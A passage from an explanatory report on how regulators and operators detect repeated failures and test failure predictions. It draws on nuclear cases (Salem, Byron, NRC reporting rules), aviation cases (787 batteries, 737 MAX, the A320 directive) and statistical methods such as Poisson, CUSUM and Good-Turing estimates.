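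Finding the cause was also difficult. After the second failure, workers moved the devices by hand and lubricated them, after which nobody could make them fail again. Maintenance engineers call this "no fault found". A part that fails in service but then passes its bench test may go back into use with its defect intact. Westinghouse examined one device and could not rule out excessive friction, because both actions would have hidden it. The company concluded that design and manufacture were not the cause and grouped the remaining explanations under maintenance.

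The NRC's consultant, Franklin Research Center, agreed that poor lubrication had hastened the failure. It also found rough latch surfaces that the factory appeared not to have honed. Westinghouse had begun honing such surfaces by hand in 1973. The NRC concluded that the main cause was excessive wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and maintenance, so Westinghouse was largely right to blame its customer. But an analyst who classified the event only as "maintenance" would have had no reason to ask which other plants still used the older latches.

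Before allowing a restart, the NRC made the owner measure the force needed to trip each breaker and the force its trip device could deliver, and repeat both measurements every six months. If the device delivered less than twice the force needed, the owner had to declare the breaker inoperable and tell the NRC before repairing it. The measurements could reveal gradual wear before a breaker stuck, and the NRC would learn of the problem before a repair destroyed the evidence. In July 1983 the NRC also sent every US reactor owner *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, which set out changes to reactor trip systems and their management. It fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

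### Corrective action programmes and the maintenance rule

Operators catch repeated failures mainly through their corrective action programmes. Appendix B, the quality assurance rules attached to the NRC's reactor regulations, requires US plants to have one. Operators must promptly identify and correct conditions that threaten quality, and for significant ones they must find the cause and act to prevent a repeat. A worker who sees a problem writes a short report, and a screening group grades it by importance. The operator formally investigates serious problems, and usually repairs minor ones and assigns them a cause code.

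This sorting is necessary because a plant generates thousands of reports a year, but it suits isolated problems better than repeated ones. The third minor report about a valve looks as minor as the first unless somebody connects them. The codes meant to make this easy depend on what each analyst thought most important. Three analysts could reasonably record the same sticking valve as a worn part, a dirty pipe and a badly written procedure, and a search for any one of these causes would find only one of the three reports.

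The maintenance rule, Section 50.65 of the same regulations, focuses instead on whether equipment is doing its job. Under paragraph (a)(2), a plant can rely on ordinary preventive maintenance as long as it can show that this keeps the equipment's performance under control. If it can't, it must move the equipment to paragraph (a)(1), set goals for it and monitor progress towards them. Under the industry's guidance, a plant has reason to consider that move when a failure that maintenance should have prevented happens again, even if the total number of failures is within the plant's limit.

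NRC inspectors applied the rule this way in late 2025 at a plant where drains in the system that collects radioactive liquid waste had clogged several times. None of the blockages was an emergency, but the inspectors found that together they cast doubt on the owner's claim that maintenance was keeping the system under control, and that the owner should have moved the system to (a)(1). The rule is less useful against unanticipated failures because the guidance does not normally count the first failure from a design or manufacturing error as one that maintenance could have prevented.

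The NRC's July 2026 proposal would revise the part of the regulations that contains both sets of rules. The NRC (2026) announcement does not mention the maintenance rule, but this is only weak evidence that the 553-page proposal leaves it unchanged. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a voluntary alternative to the quality assurance rules in Appendix B, with requirements graded by how much each piece of equipment matters to safety and risk. The proposal would also remove NRC oversight of suppliers, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. That oversight would matter in a case like Salem's, where one question was how a supplier had finished a latch. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

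The US Department of Energy, which oversees its own laboratories and nuclear weapons sites, gave recurring occurrences a separate category, R, in its 2003 occurrence-reporting manual. Contractors had to review their events periodically, including those too small to report individually, and report any pattern they found. This requirement addresses the weakness of grading events one at a time, but someone still has to decide that two events are the same.

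### The lost phase at Byron

That decision was the hard part of a case that began on 30 January 2012 at the Byron plant in Illinois. Grid power arrives on three conductors, called phases A, B and C. That day, a porcelain insulator in the switchyard broke, and the phase C conductor of the line supplying Unit 2 came away from its switch.

Each of the unit's two safety switchboards had a pair of relays to detect a loss of grid power. One measured the voltage between phases A and B, and the other measured it between B and C. The system would disconnect the grid and start the emergency diesel generators only if both relays detected low voltage, so that one faulty relay could not cut off a healthy supply. When phase C was lost, the voltage between A and B stayed normal. The NRC's *Information Notice 2012-03* (2012) explains that only one relay in each pair detected the problem, so the system did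 not disconnect the grid or start the generators.

The reactor shut down automatically, because the protection for its coolant pumps needed only one relay to trip on each of two switchboards. But the safety equipment was still drawing unbalanced power, and its pumps began to cut out as the current in the remaining phases rose. Emergency procedures did not cover the situation, the lights indicating a live supply were on, and the safety switchboards had no abnormal alarms. According to Byron Station's *Unit 2 Loss of Normal Offsite Power and Reactor Trip* (2012), the crew checked the voltage on all three phases and found two at about 2.6 kilovolts instead of about 4.2. A colleague sent outside reported smoke near the transformers, but this later proved to be steam. After about eight minutes the crew disconnected the grid by hand, and both diesel generators started.

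Four days later Byron voluntarily warned the NRC that other plants might have the same weakness, because its engineers believed the relay arrangement was typical of the industry. According to an early NRC record of the notification, their first analysis indicated that in a real accident the emergency pumps would have pulled the voltage down far enough to trigger the relays. But by the end of March they had changed their minds and judged that an accident at the same time as the lost phase would probably have exceeded the NRC's limits for emergency core cooling.

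### Earlier events filed under other causes

Byron's report to the NRC also had to list previous similar events. It named two at the plant, from 1996 and 2008, both involving failed insulators, and concluded that the lessons from them would not have prevented this one. The NRC searched for lost phases instead and found a different history:

- In December 2005 the grid operator noticed that one phase of a line serving the FitzPatrick and Nine Mile Point plants in New York was carrying no current. A connector had been broken for about three weeks.
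- In November 2007 workers at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania were looking into small voltage differences when they found a broken conductor. It had been broken for 26 days.

Neither line normally carried much power, so nothing stopped working when one broke. The plants tested these lines by measuring voltage, but at Beaver Valley the transformer recreated the missing voltage from the two healthy phases, so the line passed its test with a conductor hanging loose.

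The plants concerned had reported these events to the NRC by early 2008. They had also fixed what they saw as the cause, by changing a test procedure or adding a computer alarm for low current. Each fix was sensible for its own site. But the reports described a broken connector, a transformer whose behaviour staff had not understood and an inadequate test. A reader would have had to look past these to see that the protection at many plants might not detect a lost phase, and the warning went unrecognised in the NRC's files for four years.

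Byron had a second repeated failure at the same time. On 28 February an insulator of the same make as the one that failed in January broke at Unit 1. The break caused a short circuit to earth, which the relays could detect, and the diesel generators started as designed. Both insulators had large areas of badly fired porcelain, a manufacturing defect. After the January failure the plant had inspected all the insulators of that type in the switchyard, using ultrasound and a test for electrical discharges, and found nothing abnormal. It eventually replaced all those serving the transformers on both units with ones from another manufacturer.

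### Databases and bulletins

A regulator has an advantage over any single plant because it receives reports from all of them. US reactor owners send the NRC a licensee event report after events that meet legal criteria, and the industry also keeps a shared database of component failures. Byron's report included the insulator's maker and model number, so another plant could look for the same part.

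A database is useful only if people review it. In a report on radiation events at power plants and in medicine and industry, the NRC admitted that its staff had overlooked a case at a Kansas City hospital. The event occurred in fiscal year 2023, but nobody flagged it as potentially abnormal until July 2025. The agency has since arranged to review the database more often.

When a regulator suspects a weakness that few plants have yet experienced, it can ask all operators about it instead of waiting for more failures. The NRC told operators about Byron in a March 2012 notice that required no reply. In July it issued a bulletin requiring the operators of all 104 operating US reactors to describe, within 90 days, how their protection would respond to a lost phase. The answers showed that no operating plant could detect the condition and respond to it automatically.

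Correcting the gap took much longer. Byron considered it to be beyond regulatory design requirements. The NRC pointed out that one of the standards it applies to protection systems lists open circuits among the single failures a design must withstand, while NEI argued that the rules for protection systems did not apply to the new equipment that would detect lost phases. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Seven* recounts how seven of the agency's engineers petitioned it over the issue. The two sides disagreed about whether Byron had been outside its design basis or had only met a hazard it had not been required to handle.

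The industry proposed a voluntary programme in 2013, with a deadline at the end of 2017, and later postponed the deadline twice. According to the closure notice in the Federal Register (2023), the new detectors kept registering nonexistent faults. They would have disconnected healthy power lines if their automatic functions had been switched on. Operators of about 65 per cent of reactors eventually chose an alarm and a manual response instead of automatic disconnection. The NRC had calculated in 2020 that automatic disconnection would not substantially improve public safety, and it closed the bulletin in March 2023, eleven years after the event. An NRC list shows that plants in Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom also lost phases in the meantime.

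### Measuring how close an event came to an accident

Most reported events do no damage, so a regulator needs a way to decide which ones deserve attention. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, estimates how close each event came to a core melt. A precursor is an event that did no serious harm but included some of the steps that lead to an accident. Analysts enter the failure into a computer model of the plant and calculate how likely the remaining steps were.

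For equipment that was out of order for some time, they calculate the increase in the probability of core damage:

ΔCDP = (F₁ − F₀) × t

F₀ is the plant's usual frequency of core damage, F₁ is the frequency with the equipment unavailable, and t is the time it was unavailable. In an invented example, a plant's usual frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year, and it rises to 5 in 100,000 without one of the diesel generators. If the generator was defective for 94 days, or about a quarter of a year, the probability of core damage increases by about 1 in 100,000. Because the increase is proportional to t, the same defect found after a week would have added less than 1 in a million.

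The threshold for such a condition is one in a million. For an event that disturbs the plant, such as a loss of grid power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given what happened. The threshold is then one in a million or the risk from a complete loss of the plant's normal means of removing heat, whichever is higher. That risk varies from plant to plant, so the threshold can too. A transformer fire at Waterford in March 2024 had a probability of 6 in a million and was not a precursor, because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million. A loss of grid power at South Texas four months later was a precursor at only 4 in a million, because the threshold there is lower.

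Both examples come from the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Plants issued 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts dismissed 141 in an initial screening, examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. They identified a tenth, a diesel generator that failed during a 24-hour test at Waterford, from an inspection, as it had no event report. The programme recorded 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period, and two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the combined risk. The NRC published the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

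Hunter reports that diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in three years, equalling the record set in 1990–1992. The trend over the decade is not statistically significant. The count also overstates the number of faults, because one failure can count as two precursors when a generator serves two reactors, as happened at Sequoyah in 2023 and Susquehanna in 2024. Where inspectors had found a failing that contributed heavily to a precursor's risk, Hunter judged that the most likely causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective action programmes, which are meant to catch repeated failures early.

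The method ranks events well when their danger is already understood, but it is weaker on unanticipated failures because a model can only calculate paths that somebody has put into it. If an analyst in 2007 had used a model that did not include the loss of a phase, the broken conductor at Beaver Valley would have looked like a spare power line out of service for a few weeks. Analysts check whether other equipment at the same plant was unavailable at the same time. But two small events at different plants can share a hidden cause and each fall below the threshold, and the calculation does not connect them.

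### One A320 upset and 6,000 aircraft

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. Passengers were hurt, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Airbus suspected one of the elevator and aileron computers, which turn the pilots' commands into movements of the control surfaces. It concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in computers running a particular version of the software.

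On 28 November Airbus alerted its customers, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before carrying passengers again. The directive covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320-family airliners in service. Technicians could fix most of them in a few hours by reinstalling the previous software. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

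The agency issued the directive after a single event and without proof of its cause, describing the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. It acted because, in the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure, and because thousands of aircraft had the same software.

### What made recognition slow or fast

The A320's fault was obvious because it injured people during a normal flight. At Salem, the manual shutdown worked so quickly that it hid the failure of the automatic one. The power lines that broke in 2005 and 2007 were backups, and the plants were running normally on their main supply. Redundancy protects the public in such cases, but it also removes the most obvious sign of failure. An operator with good backups therefore has to look for failures deliberately, by testing each part separately and checking after every shutdown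 which parts worked.

The test also has to measure the right thing. Voltage readings could not reveal the missing phase at Beaver Valley, but current readings revealed one in New York. At Salem, the printout already contained the answer, but investigators had asked a different question, so more data would not have helped.

Recognition also depended on whether one organisation was responsible for the whole design. Airbus knew which aircraft had the software and could compare the flight with its own design. No single company had a similar overview of the electrical protection at US reactors, so the connection was not made until the NRC made it. Airbus could also announce a fleet-wide flaw more easily because its remedy was quick, inexpensive and reversible, while reactor owners had to install new detectors that might themselves disconnect a working power supply.

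The comparison is a little unfair to the nuclear industry, because timing starts from a dramatic event in the A320 case and from a broken connector that harmed nobody in the lost-phase case. If earlier, milder upsets from the same cause had been mistaken for turbulence, the A320 case would look slower too.

### Normalisation of deviance

A well-known explanation for slow recognition is that people get used to the warnings they see. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

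Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that the gas had eroded one. They investigated, calculated that the seal had a safety margin and accepted the risk. More flights came back with damaged rings, but each safe landing seemed to confirm the calculation, so the engineers came to expect damage that would once have alarmed them. Vaughan stresses that the engineers were following NASA's procedures, which makes her account more troubling than one about managers breaking rules.

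The night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, with temperatures forecast to be close to freezing, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings. Those discussing the risk compared temperatures only among flights with O-ring damage, where the pattern was unclear. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included the undamaged flights as well, and found damage on three of the 20 flights launched at 66°F or above and on all four launched at 63°F or below.

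Vaughan's idea applies when people notice a deviation and then accept it. It fits the first failure at Salem poorly, because nobody knew that the shutdown of 22 February had failed. The earlier breaker failures fit slightly better, but the owner treated them as faults to repair rather than as normal behaviour. The closest parallel at Salem is in the control room, where operators had stopped trusting the alarm panel because of trouble with it and neighbouring panels. On 25 February they confirmed its alarms on other instruments before acting, so they took longer to shut the reactor down.

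Normalisation of deviance also does not explain why the industry missed the lost phases before 2012. Staff who found a broken conductor declared the line out of service and repaired it, so the deviation never became routine, but they did not know about the other cases. The years after 2012 are more debatable. Operators kept reactors running with a weakness they all knew about while the deadline slipped, which could be called normalisation. However, Byron had quickly added an alarm and assigned an operator to watch the voltage, and the NRC kept the question open until it had checked the fixes. The A320 case is the opposite of Vaughan's, because Airbus and the regulator refused to treat a single safe landing as evidence that the aircraft could tolerate the fault.

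## How to test whether failures exceed what the design predicted

An approved analysis usually predicts some failures, so a repeated failure does not by itself show that the analysis was wrong. To test the prediction, an analyst needs the predicted rate, the number of failures, and the exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which the failures occurred, such as flight hours, miles, or demands on a pump.

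### The Poisson test

If failures happen independently and at a constant rate λ, the expected number in an exposure T is μ = λT. The Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k failures:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

The test adds up this probability for the observed count and every higher one. A very small total means that this many failures would be unlikely if the predicted rate were right.

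The Boeing 787 has two lithium-ion batteries of the same model. One is the main battery, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground. On 7 January 2013 a mechanic in Boston found smoke and flames coming from the auxiliary battery of a parked Japan Airlines 787. Nine days later the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan.

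The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Boston fire. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent, or release its contents under pressure, about once in 10 million flight hours. Both batteries had vented before the fleet reached 52,000 hours. The expected number of events by then was 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.0052, and the chance of two or more was

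1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135

or about 1 in 74,000. If Boeing's figure applied to each battery instead of each aircraft, the exposure doubles and the chance is about 1 in 19,000.

The observed rate, one event per 26,000 hours, was nearly 400 times Boeing's prediction. Two events are too few to measure a rate well, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from one event in about 7,000 hours to one in about 215,000. But even the lowest rate in that range is more than 40 times the prediction. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three cell-overheating events in under 250,000 flight hours, which is a lower rate but still about 120 times the prediction.

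### What the battery assessment left out

A Poisson test can show that a prediction is probably wrong, but finding out why takes an investigation. Boeing's figure came from GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries. GS Yuasa estimated a failure rate from its record of about 14,000 industrial cells of a similar design in service, none of which had vented. The NTSB accepted that this method was normal industry practice, but found no documented analysis comparing the operation of the industrial cells with the conditions cells would experience on an aircraft, such as repeated changes of altitude.

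Boeing also underestimated how bad a failure could be. It assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would make only that cell vent, without a fire, and that overcharging was the only known way to start a fire. The first assumption relied heavily on a November 2006 test in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a development battery. The neighbouring cells became hotter but did not vent. In Boston, the failure spread to all eight cells.

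That battery was well below its maximum operating temperature, and its case was not electrically grounded, although it would be on the aircraft. The design also changed later. After the two incidents, Japanese investigators ran the nail test on three batteries, and the failure spread in the two that were grounded. The original test, like Boeing's test of a new, dry fuselage before the Aloha accident, had left out conditions that mattered.

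The NTSB never established what caused the short circuit in Boston. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded the country's 787s on the day of the second failure. It let them return in April 2013 with more insulation between the cells and a steel enclosure that carries smoke out of the aircraft. These changes limit the damage from a failing cell, whatever the cause.

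### Why a probability calculated afterwards exaggerates

The figure of 1 in 74,000 is the chance of seeing two or more events if Boeing's prediction was right, not the chance that the prediction was right. It makes the events look more surprising than they were, because an airliner's safety assessment contains many predicted rates and people do this calculation only for a part that has just failed. If an assessment contained 1,000 correct predictions, each with a 1 in 74,000 chance of looking this bad, the chance that at least one would do so is about 1.3 per cent. The calculation also includes hours only up to just after the second failure, when the rate looks worst.

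One remedy is to discard the failure that drew attention and count only later ones. If the Boston fire is excluded, the predicted chance of at least one battery event in the fleet's entire 52,000 hours was about 1 in 190. The chance for the nine days before the second failure was lower still, because they covered only a small part of those hours. A chance of 1 in 190 is much less extreme than 1 in 74,000, but it is still strong evidence against the prediction.

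The two failures might also have been related, perhaps through a bad batch of cells. The Poisson formula assumes independence, so a shared cause would make two failures in nine days less surprising. It would not justify Boeing's figure, because a failure rate for cells in service has to include the effects of bad batches.

### What a record without failures can show

GS Yuasa's estimate raises a more general problem, which is how much anyone can learn from a record with no failures in it. The probability of a clean record over an exposure T is e^(−λT). Analysts usually look for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance, and treat it as the upper limit. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The limit at 95 per cent confidence is therefore

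λ ≤ 3 / T

The rule also works for demands or other trials, with the number of trials in place of T. It gave the 3 per cent limit for shared causes after 100 pump failures, none of which had a shared cause.

A new fleet can disprove a very low predicted failure rate within weeks, but it cannot confirm one before the aircraft retire. If the 787 fleet had reached 52,000 hours with no battery failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been one in about 17,000 hours, nearly 600 times the rate Boeing predicted. Confirming Boeing's rate of one in 10 million hours would have taken 30 million hours without a failure. Confirming the billion-hour standard for critical subsystems would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion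 hours.

GS Yuasa's record may have been better than this suggests. With eight cells in a battery, a battery failure rate of one in 10 million hours means a cell failure rate of one in 80 million. Showing that rate requires 240 million cell-hours without a failure, which 14,000 cells in continuous service would accumulate in about two years. The weak assumption was that an hour in an industrial installation was equivalent to an hour on an aircraft, and no amount of industrial service could have tested that.

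### Detecting a rising rate

Operators often check the count of the same failure every month, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the analysis predicts two failures a month across a fleet, and the operator investigates any month with five or more. If the prediction is right, the chance of a false alarm is about 5 per cent in any one month, but about 73 per cent over two years. The rule is also poor at finding real problems, because a fleet could have four failures every month for a year without triggering it.

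A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this by carrying any excess forward. The operator first chooses a reference value between the predicted rate λ₀ and a rate λ₁ that would be unacceptable. For Poisson counts the best choice is

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀)

If four failures a month would be unacceptable, k is 2 ÷ ln 2, or about 2.9, which the operator can round to 3. Each month the operator adds the number of failures, x, to a running sum and subtracts 3, but never lets the sum fall below zero:

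Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 3)

An alarm follows when the sum reaches a threshold, which in this example is 5.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

No month has five failures, so the simpler rule would have missed the increase, but the running sum reaches 5 in month 9. A threshold of 3 would have triggered the alarm in month 6.

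A lower threshold detects an increase sooner but produces more false alarms. While the true rate remains at two a month, a threshold of 5 produces a false alarm about once in 16 years on average, and a threshold of 3 about once in three years. If the rate doubles to four a month, the average wait for an alarm is about five months with the higher threshold and a little over three with the lower. To reduce both false alarms and delay, an operator needs more data each month, for example from pooling records with other operators.

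Other sequential tests have two limits, one for deciding that the rate has risen and another for deciding that it has not, so an investigator can also rule out a suspected fault early. Medical device makers in the European Union can use tests like these to meet their legal duty to report significant increases in certain incidents.

### Estimating what has not yet failed

A CUSUM can only follow a type of failure that somebody has already identified. The number of types that have appeared exactly once gives a clue to how many remain unseen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the estimate from their wartime codebreaking. If a record contains N failures, and n₁ of them are the only one of their type, then

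P(the next failure is of a new type) ≈ n₁ / N

If an operator has recorded 40 failures and 12 are of types seen only once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 12 ÷ 40, or 30 per cent. Each of those 12 would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 39 failures, and the next failure is in much the same position relative to the 40 already recorded.

The operator should therefore expect about three of the next ten failures to be of new types. If 40 failures represent a year of service, a new type will appear about once a month. But 40 failures give only a rough estimate. If another five types had appeared twice each, the standard error would be about 11 percentage points. The rule also does not predict how serious the new failures will be.

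The estimate of the unseen share assumes that future failures will come from the same mixture of types as past ones, that failures are independent, and that analysts classify them consistently. If analysts file the same fault under different cause codes, they count one type as several one-off types, which makes the unseen share look larger. Repairs also change the mixture. If the operator fixes the most common faults, there will be fewer failures, but a larger share of them will be new.

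Frequent software updates violate the first assumption. Each update removes some faults and may add others, so last month's failures came from a different version of the program. A developer who updates every two weeks can either use only the failures since the last update, which may be very few, or combine failures from several versions and assume that little changed between them.

The zero-failure limit has the same problem, because exposure restarts at zero for every part of the program that an update could affect. Conventional programs often have separate modules, so a developer may be able to show that an update leaves most of them unaffected. This is much harder for a retrained AI model, since retraining can change its answers on any subject.

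### The FAA's forecast after the first 737 MAX crash

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused an automatic control function called MCAS to push the nose down. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November to remind pilots how to respond. The agency then estimated the risk of further crashes with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which follows a chain of events from a fault to an accident and assigns a probability to each step.

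*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that even with the directive in force, the FAA forecast more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing did not change the software. The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a 30-year life, and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. An FAA board reviewed the analysis on 11 December. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people.

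The FAA forecast 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, or one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The committee's staff read this as one fatal crash every two years, but the fleet in December 2018 was less than a tenth of the forecast size. For a fleet averaging 400 aircraft over the seven months to July 2019, the forecast rate gives a 2 to 3 per cent chance of another crash before the new software arrived. The FAA's figures therefore implied a smaller immediate risk than the staff's reading, which makes the decision look less reckless, but the risk was still large to accept for a known defect that could kill everyone on board.

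More seriously, the forecast fitted the fleet's record badly. The MAX fleet had about 240 aircraft at the time of the Lion Air crash, and the first had entered service 17 months earlier, so the fleet had at most 340 aircraft-years of service. At the forecast rate, the expected number of crashes by then was less than 0.04, but one had already happened. The forecast was credible only if that crash had been very bad luck or the directive had made pilots much more likely to respond correctly.

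The forecast therefore depended mostly on the assumption about pilots. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the same kind of fault in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to recognise and react to such a fault in four seconds. The committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing had given the FAA the simulator result. With an assumed failure rate of one pilot in ten instead of one in 100, the forecast would have been about 150 crashes over the fleet's life, with a more than 20 per cent chance of a crash before July 2019.

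The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, defended the decision at a congressional hearing in December 2019. According to Aerospace America, he said the agency had thought the directive would be enough. He also said the FAA had not really known the root cause of the crash. But he later acknowledged in writing that the FAA knew after the accident that MCAS had reacted to false data from a faulty sensor, and that the agency had already decided on a design change when it issued the directive.

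Two later reviews found weaknesses in the method. According to HSToday, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA had broadly followed its own process, but that its guidance was more than a decade old and it lacked measured data on how pilots react in abnormal situations. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), which Congress ordered, found no guidance on uncertainty and no proper way to assess crew reliability. Analysts could choose to check how varying one input changed the result, but they did not examine the combined effect of several uncertain inputs.

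The National Academies did not judge the FAA's MAX forecast because the FAA refused to discuss its analysis with the panel, but their criticism still applies to it. A board would have found it harder to justify continued flights if it had seen a range from about 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent, depending on an unmeasured assumption about pilots, rather than one number.

In 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 after two battery failures that killed nobody. But after the second 737 MAX crash, it waited to obtain and interpret more detailed data before grounding the fleet, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*.

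### Errors in the count and the exposure

Every test in this section can mislead if some failures go unreported. If people report only a fraction r of failures, the observed rate is r times the true rate, and a record with no reported failures supports only the weaker limit λ ≤ 3/(rT). If they report one failure in ten, the limit is ten times higher than it would be with full reporting. A burning battery on an airliner is hard to overlook, so the 787 count was probably complete, but minor faults that harm nobody are much easier to miss.

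Trends stay visible if the fraction of failures that people report is steady, but publicity can change that fraction suddenly. Suppose car owners report 10 per cent of brake faults in a normal month, and 30 per cent after a brake fault makes the news. The count triples although the brakes are no worse, and a CUSUM will probably raise an alarm. An analyst can check whether reports of unrelated faults rose at the same time, or count only crashes and other events that people would have reported anyway. Sorting failures by the date they happened also helps, because publicity often prompts people to report old ones.

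Exposure can be unknown, or measured in the wrong unit. A manufacturer may know how many products it has sold but not how many are still in use, and outsiders rarely know how many conversations an AI system has had. Flight hours may have been a poor measure of exposure for the 787 batteries. In the NTSB's tests, one cell overheated badly under the heavy current needed to start the auxiliary power unit, and repeated starts made the overheating worse. If starts caused the damage, two aircraft with equal flight hours could have had very different risks.

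Running many tests at once produces false alarms even when every prediction is right. A regulator who tests 200 components every month at the 1 per cent level will get about two a month. The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable overall chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance below 5 per cent across 200 components, the regulator would flag only results that had less than a 1 in 4,000 chance of occurring if the prediction were right. The two 787 failures would be flagged even if the regulator were testing 3,700 predictions.

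Such a strict standard would also miss real problems. After the Boston fire alone, the probability was about 1 in 190, which would not have passed a test designed for 200 components. The FAA had a burnt battery to examine, so it did not need a stronger statistical result to take the fire seriously. It announced a review of the 787's critical systems four days after the fire.

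## What nuclear plants must report

When a nuclear plant operator in the United States finds a second failure like the first, two sections of the reactor regulations determine whether it must be reported. Section 50.72 covers when a plant must telephone the NRC, and Section 50.73 covers when it must send a written licensee event report. Both took effect in broadly their present form in January 1984, partly because of lessons from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Neither section requires a report after a set number of failures. Their criteria mostly depend on how an event or condition affected the plant's safety functions, or could have affected them. For 17 years, however, one criterion depended only on whether the plant still matched its approved analysis.

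### The deleted criterion

The NRC's *Licensee Event Report System* (1983) required operators to report any event or condition that put a plant "outside the design basis", whether or not it was significant. If an engineer found an old calculation error that took the plant outside its design basis, the operator had to report it even if the equipment would still have done its job. Operators also had to report unanalysed conditions, which are plant states that the safety analysis never examined, but only if the condition significantly compromised safety.

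By the late 1990s the NRC's staff wanted to drop this criterion. *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors* (Travers, 1999), a paper from the agency's executive director for operations to its commissioners, explains that the staff wanted to stop collecting reports of design and analysis defects that mattered little to safety, receive information the agency would use, and make the criteria clearer. Plants would still have to report serious cases under other criteria, such as those for a system that could not perform its function or serious damage to the containment.

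Travers expected that some people might think the NRC was giving up reports it needed. But the staff had reviewed a sample of old reports and believed that no significant event would go unreported. It planned to ask the public for counterexamples.

The same paper gives a reason to be cautious about such reviews. Earlier drafts would also have deleted the criterion for unanalysed conditions, supposedly because other criteria would catch every event worth reporting. The expert committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety recommended the deletion. The staff kept the criterion after identifying significant events that met none of the others.

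To replace the "outside the design basis" criterion, the NRC first proposed that operators report any component whose ability to do its job was "significantly degraded", if the same condition could reasonably be expected to affect similar components in the plant. The NRC received 27 letters on the whole package of changes, 24 from plant operators and two from industry groups. Most commenters objected strongly to this proposal. They argued that the other criteria already caught significant events, and that nobody could apply "significantly degraded" consistently. They also said that staff would have to screen every failure of a single component and would file many more reports of little value, when the purpose was to have fewer.

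The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) adopted the deletion in October 2000, effective January 2001. It also kept a replacement but reworded it. The reworded version requires operators to report any event or condition in which a single cause could have prevented two or more trains or channels in different systems from fulfilling a safety function. It bases the test on the loss of a function rather than the state of a component, and takes the phrase "could have prevented" from a criterion that operators already knew how to apply.

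The NRC estimated that reporting took about 700 hours a year for each reactor. The whole set of amendments would take about 200 hours to introduce and then save 132 hours a year. The agency also expected the deletion and the new criterion together to reduce the number of reports. It had asked whether losing the old reports would harm its oversight of reactors, and nobody gave an example of such harm. This is only weak evidence that oversight would not suffer, since nearly all the letters came from companies that would benefit from the change.

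The new criterion suits repeated failures better than the old one, which applied whether or not there was a shared cause. However, the NRC loses weak signals because small design discrepancies no longer reach it by this route. Plants must still deal with them under other rules, but a pattern among them could matter even if no single one did. The staff's review of old reports looked for significant events, so it could not have measured this loss. More reports might not have helped, though, since the NRC took years to connect even the reports of broken power lines from 2005 and 2007.

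### What the present criteria cover

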